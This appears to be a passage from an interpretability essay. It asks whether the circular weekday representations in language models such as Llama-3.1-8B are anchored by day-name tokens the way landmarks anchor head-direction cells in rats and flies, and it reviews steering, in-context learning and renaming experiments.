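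Asking what day Christmas falls on in 2026 does reveal the difference. If both models have learned their texts well, the first answers Friday and the second Saturday. The second answer is wrong by a day in ordinary English, but right by the standard of the texts we trained that model on, where "Saturday" is the name for the day we call Friday. The circle is the same in both models, so it does not favour either standard. The answers differ because the writers of the two sets of texts use the words differently.

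This works only if the renaming is consistent. If we rename the days in a random half of the documents, without marking which ones, the best prediction for the day of Christmas 2026 becomes about half Friday and half Saturday. Where a document contains a clue, such as a remark that offices close on "Monday", the model could learn to follow that document's usage, much as Gemma 2 2B uses context to recognise May as a month.

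Alternatively, suppose we rename the days everywhere except next to dates. Texts with dates still give 27 December 2026 as a Sunday, while all other texts put the main church services on "Monday". A model that combined the two would predict services on 28 December, but notices that give only the date of the service would give 27 December. No single way of matching names to days fits all these texts. But the order of the days is the same in all of them, so the conflict need not disturb the weekday circle.

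## Testing whether a weekday circle can be rotated

Turning a white card by 90 degrees shows whether the card sets a rat's offset. A language model has no card, but there are comparable ways to test what ties its weekday circle to the day names. Number the days d from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. With even spacing, the angle of each day on the circle is

θ = 360d/7 + φ

The circle has turned if φ has changed while the order and spacing of the days have stayed the same. A turn of one place, about 51 degrees, would put Monday where Tuesday was, Tuesday where Wednesday was, and so on.

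Researchers could look for such a turn, or for what makes one possible, in several ways:

- Change the text before the day name. If the circle turns, the offset depends on context, as a rat's can depend on its enclosure.
- Use the day names in a new way in the prompt. If the circle turns, a prompt can override the tie that the model learned in training.
- Move the activations along the circle. This leaves the tie alone, but it shows how later layers treat positions at and between the days.
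- Exchange the weights of the day names. This shows whether the rest of the network can work with a different tie.
- Compare languages. If "Monday" and the French "lundi" lead to the same point, several sets of names can anchor one circle.

Researchers have changed the context, given models a conflicting order and moved the activations. No published experiment seems to have renamed the days in a prompt, exchanged their weights or compared weekday circles across languages.

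### Changing the text before the day

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured how ordinary text moves the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 49,678 web-page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and recorded the last token's activations in layer 28 of 32. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and analysed the rest.

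The circle looked badly smeared. Points for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. Different contexts might have rotated the circle by different amounts or shifted it sideways. To find out which, the team replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven points with identical preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven from each point. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters in their usual directions.

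Subtracting the average of the seven points separates a push from a rotation. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred at (0, 0), and a context moves every point up by 0.5. Monday moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), so its angle from the old centre changes from 0 to 27 degrees. Thursday's angle changes from 154 to 134 degrees. Monday has moved anticlockwise and Thursday clockwise, whereas a rotation would have moved both in the same direction. The average of the seven points is now (0, 0.5), and subtracting it returns every day to its original position. A rotation about the centre would leave the average at (0, 0), so subtracting it would change nothing and the rotation would still be visible.

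Ordinary context therefore moves the seven points together without rotating them. In Taube and colleagues' rats, by contrast, the cells mostly took up new preferred directions when a rectangular enclosure replaced the cylinder. But the excerpts are a mild test, because writers on the web use "Monday" to mean Monday, which gives little cause for the circle to rotate. The test is more like moving a rat between many rooms that all have the card on the north wall.

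The team also read the activations at tokens after the day name. At those tokens, it could seldom tell which day the text had mentioned, and the circle shrank to about a tenth of its radius. A rat's bump, by contrast, persists when the card disappears. But the excerpts did not require the model to remember the day. Earlier experiments found that in questions about weekdays, the model copies the day to the last token.

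Clock times are another possible source of rotation. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" move a weekday's point slightly towards the day before, which suggested that the angle might encode the time as well as the day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle followed the clock evenly, a time close to midnight should lie about 25 degrees from the day's average. The time moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

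The small shifts around the circle also barely changed the time the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway along the arc to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving them the same distance in a direction that separates late from early times, but does not follow the circle, made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model evidently stores the time of day somewhere other than the weekday circle.

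### Giving the model a conflicting order

A prompt can also put the day names in an order that conflicts with the calendar. In *ICLR*, a paper on how models learn from a prompt without changing their weights, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged the seven days in scrambled order on a new ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt filled with pairs of neighbours from this ring. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and ranks them by how much variation each accounts for.

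In layer 21, the ordinary calendar ring remained in the first two components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions changed more than the calendar ring did. At first, the model tended to follow a day with one of its calendar neighbours, but this tendency dropped quickly, and with enough examples the model increasingly chose neighbours from the scrambled ring.

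The theory that explains the weekday circle from word counts also predicts that evenly spaced days have a weaker pattern that goes round the ring twice in a week, so a ring in the third and fourth components is not surprising. If a scrambled order happened to resemble this pattern, it might seem to be present before the model had learned anything from the prompt. But Park and colleagues also found that, in these two components, days that were neighbours on the new ring moved closer together as the prompt grew longer, which is better evidence than the picture alone.

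Scrambling the week is different from turning it, because turning a card keeps the preferred directions in the same order. No value of φ can change the calendar order into a scrambled one. A prompt made only of neighbouring pairs cannot specify a turn, because the list of pairs would be the same if every name moved forward by one day: Monday would still be next to Tuesday, and Sunday next to Monday. To specify a turn, the prompt would have to mention something outside the circle, such as dates or the weekend.

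It is also unclear whether the model uses the new arrangement. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for a related experiment, in which Park's team arranged 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. The model can name a valid neighbour by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating the word that followed it. To do so, it uses components that copy information from each token to the next. Because consecutive words in the prompt are always neighbours on the grid, this copying mixes each word's activations with those of its neighbours, which could create the grid.

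Arditi tested this explanation in two ways. Mixing each of sixteen random lists of numbers once with the average of its neighbours produced a clear grid. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 32 of the components that copy from the previous token disrupted the grid and cut the model's accuracy from about 90 to 30 per cent. Switching off 32 components that find and repeat earlier continuations left the grid in place but still cut accuracy to about 40 per cent, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. If the same explanation applies to the scrambled week, its ring may only reflect which names were next to each other in the prompt.

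In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave the same model a mixture of sequences from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. Both arrangements appeared in its activations, in separate sets of directions. When they transferred late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model preferred grid neighbours, including pairs of words that had never occurred together in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt could have contained those pairs, so the model might have copied the answers while processing it. The separate sets of directions are harder to explain by copying alone.

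Even a real arrangement in a model's activations may be of little use outside the task that created it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four open models with unrelated words arranged on grids and lines. The models usually continued a sequence correctly when it was already in their own reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, although their activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

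In another task, the models saw a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy was about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which can reason at length before answering, did better on lines but failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues did not test weekdays or the stronger models of late 2026.

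In the weekday experiment, Llama-3.1-8B kept its calendar ring and represented the prompt's new order in other directions in its activation space. A fly that learns a second scene instead uses the same ring with a different offset in that scene.

### Moving the activations along the circle

Experimenters can also move a model's activations directly, much as they moved the fly's bump with light. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations at the end of the prompt, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

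When the team moved the activations along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving them in a straight line across the circle made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the model's outputs, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

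The reverse procedure gave a similar result. The team chose a smooth series of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve better than straight lines did, scoring 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match.

The response was much less even when Gupta and colleagues moved the activations at the day name itself, in layer 2. A small movement along the circle had little effect near each day, but the output changed rapidly between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small step along the circle changed later activations 3.7 times as much between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Removing the scores of the day names from the output weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it, so the existence of seven separate tokens does not fully explain it.

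Both results can be right because the two experiments changed different information at different depths. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared both kinds of change in three models. Changing the starting month at its own token affected the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the activations at the last token towards those for another answer worked mainly in the last third. The same division held for weekdays and clock times. Gupta's team, working in layer 2, was therefore changing the day mentioned in the text, while Wurgaft's team was changing an answer that the model had nearly finished computing.

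The number of remaining layers matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer pulls a point towards the nearest day. Let x be the point's position on the arc from Monday (0) to Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. A point at 0.7 moves to 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96. After one layer the output still changes fairly smoothly with x, but after three it is close to a step. Gupta and colleagues observed this kind of sharpening from layer to layer. When they repeated the early test with the other team's questions, the response was still step-like.

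The smooth response near the output is therefore poor evidence that positions between days mean anything in the earlier layers. Uncertainty between two days does not seem to place activations between them on the circle either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. As the sentence became less certain, they moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the sentence was certain.

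This limits the comparison with a ring attractor. A rat's offset can take any value, and its bump can rest anywhere on the ring. The early weekday circle seems to have only seven usable positions, so it would probably work normally only if we turned it by a whole number of positions. If we turned it by 20 degrees, later layers would probably still treat most points as their original days.

Moving an activation also doesn't change which point each weekday name maps to. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so if we move the activations for one mention of Monday to Tuesday's point, the next mention of Monday still maps to Monday's point. In contrast, the flies that Kim and colleagues trained kept their new offset after the stimulation stopped.

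### Renaming days, exchanging weights and comparing languages

The closest published experiment to renaming the days redefined other words. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, a prompt might say that "letter" means "mouse" and then ask for the last word of "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (such as "letter") from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the usual word (such as "mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

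The new meanings were easy to undo. After the instruction, an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs was enough to make "mouse" the preferred answer again. Without an instruction, such sentences had almost no effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky measured only the model's outputs, so we do not know whether the activations for "letter" moved towards those for "mouse".

A weekday version could prompt a model to treat each name as meaning the following day, then test it with questions about dates, weekends and intervals. Correct answers alone would not show whether the circle had turned, so the experiment would also need to measure where the names lie on it. If the point for "Monday" moves to Tuesday's old position and the other six names move one place in the same direction, the prompt has turned the circle. If the answers change but the points do not move, the model is translating between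 the names' old and new meanings somewhere else.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that permuting the input and output weights in the same way only relabels a model, as in the thought experiment with renamed days. An experimenter who permuted both sets of weights this way would therefore learn nothing about the circle.

A useful test would be to freeze the middle layers, train only the weights of the day names on text with shifted names, and see whether training produces the shifted tie between names and the circle. We know this tie exists because shifting both the input and output weights by one day produces it, but training might arrive at something else. Exchanging only the input weights would be less informative, since it follows from how the model works that the answers would change.

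*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes models that give every token a new random list of numbers for each text and use the same lists to produce the output, so no token can keep a permanent position. This design is useful for testing whether a network can anchor a ring afresh for each text, as a rat can in a new enclosure.

A related experiment counts against that possibility. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on arithmetic in which each symbol could stand for a different element in every sequence. The tasks included addition on rings of three to ten elements, and the seven-element ring has the same arithmetic as the days of the week. If a network had worked like the head-direction system, it might have kept a ring and used the examples in each sequence to assign each symbol to a point on it.

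The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy without the kind of circle that forms when symbols have fixed meanings. They copied facts from earlier in the sequence, recognised the symbol that acts like zero, and used other facts to rule out answers. Keeping each token's meaning fixed may therefore help a circle form. These networks were small and had never learned a calendar, so a language model that already has a weekday circle might behave differently.

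Comparing languages would show whether different names can anchor the same circle. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined how models trained on five languages continue a list of weekdays. The middle layers used circuits shared across the languages, while the early and late layers were more specific to each language. We would expect this if "Monday" and "lundi" led to one circle, much as sight and smell can both anchor a mouse's head-direction cells. But the study did not measure a weekday circle, and languages could share circuits without placing the weekdays at the same angles.

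Some languages number the same weekday differently. The Mandarin name for Monday contains the number one, whereas the Portuguese name contains the word for "second". If both names led to the same point on the circle, the position would depend on the day rather than on the numeral in its name.

### Comparing tokens with landmarks

The claim that tokens fix the content of a weekday circle, as landmarks do for a head-direction code, has five parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

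| Claim | Landmarks and head direction | Tokens and the weekday circle |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor sets the zero point | When a card turns, the preferred directions usually follow | Each name's input weights determine the point to which it leads |
| The tie is learned | Flies can learn a new offset within minutes | The model learns the tie in training, after which it normally stays fixed |
| A reset leaves the ring intact | The bump and the angles between cells survive | Changing the weights can do this, but nobody has shown that a prompt can |
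| A reset carries every point along | Head-direction cells recorded together shift by the same angle | Untested, and the weights of one name can change alone |
| Later processing shares the frame | The fly compares its heading with a goal on the same ring | Input and output names agree after training, but a change to one need not reach the other |

The argument that head direction and weekday codes get their content in the same way starts with their learned connections. In the model of Skaggs and colleagues, each view of the card has its own set of learned connections to the ring. Similarly, each day name has its own set of input weights. Both systems therefore learn a mapping from something outside the ring to a position on it, and the mapping would work equally well if every position were shifted by one place.

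A defender of the comparison can also discount the difference in learning speed. A fly learns while it walks, whereas a language model learns during training. This affects when an experimenter can reset the tie, but not necessarily what the tie does.

The strongest reason to reject the comparison is that nothing we know of makes the seven names move together. When a rat sees the card from one direction, the view sets the position of the whole activity bump, and turning signals then carry the same offset to headings from which the card is out of sight. If learned views disagreed about the offset, turning would reveal the conflict. Once a language model's training has ended, no similar process keeps its day names consistent with each other. We could swap the input weights of Monday and Tuesday without changing the other five names.

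May lies off the month circle in simple word embeddings, so it is a real example of one name moving independently. The shared movement that Gupta and colleagues found is not a counterexample, because it doesn't change any day's angle once we subtract the average.

The rat's φ is therefore a single quantity that one card can change for every cell at once. In a trained language model, φ may only summarise seven separate ties that happen to agree. A defender could reply that the rat's views also have separate connections, and that patterns in the training text make the day names agree, as turning signals do for the views. This is a good reply for the training period. We could test it by training a model further on text that mentions only three days, each under the next day's name, and checking whether the other four names also shift. In the equivalent test, some flies learned a new offset on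 half the ring and applied it to the whole scene.

The shared frame also needs a qualification. Suppose a model reads every day name as p days later than usual, and writes the answer with names that have shifted by q places. Asked for the day k days after day d, it names the day

d + k + p − q

The answer is correct by the old weekday names if p and q are equal. The fly's heading and goal have to meet the same condition, and the fly can meet it by copying its current bump position when it stores a goal. A language model with separate input and output weights has to learn to match p and q, and changing one set of weights doesn't change the other. Some models use the same weights for both, so p and q change together, but then the change only relabels the model.

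Even if the two ends shifted equally, the zero point could still matter in between. The addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B requires August to lead to the number 8, so turning only the month circle would make the addition start from the wrong number. In a fly's steering circuit, by contrast, the offset cancels.

Like landmarks, tokens therefore set the circle's zero point through a learned association. We have much less reason to think that the whole weekday circle can shift to a new offset, as a rat's head-direction ring does when the cue card is rotated. "Token anchoring" is a fair name for how tokens label the circle, provided we do not assume that the labels rotate together.
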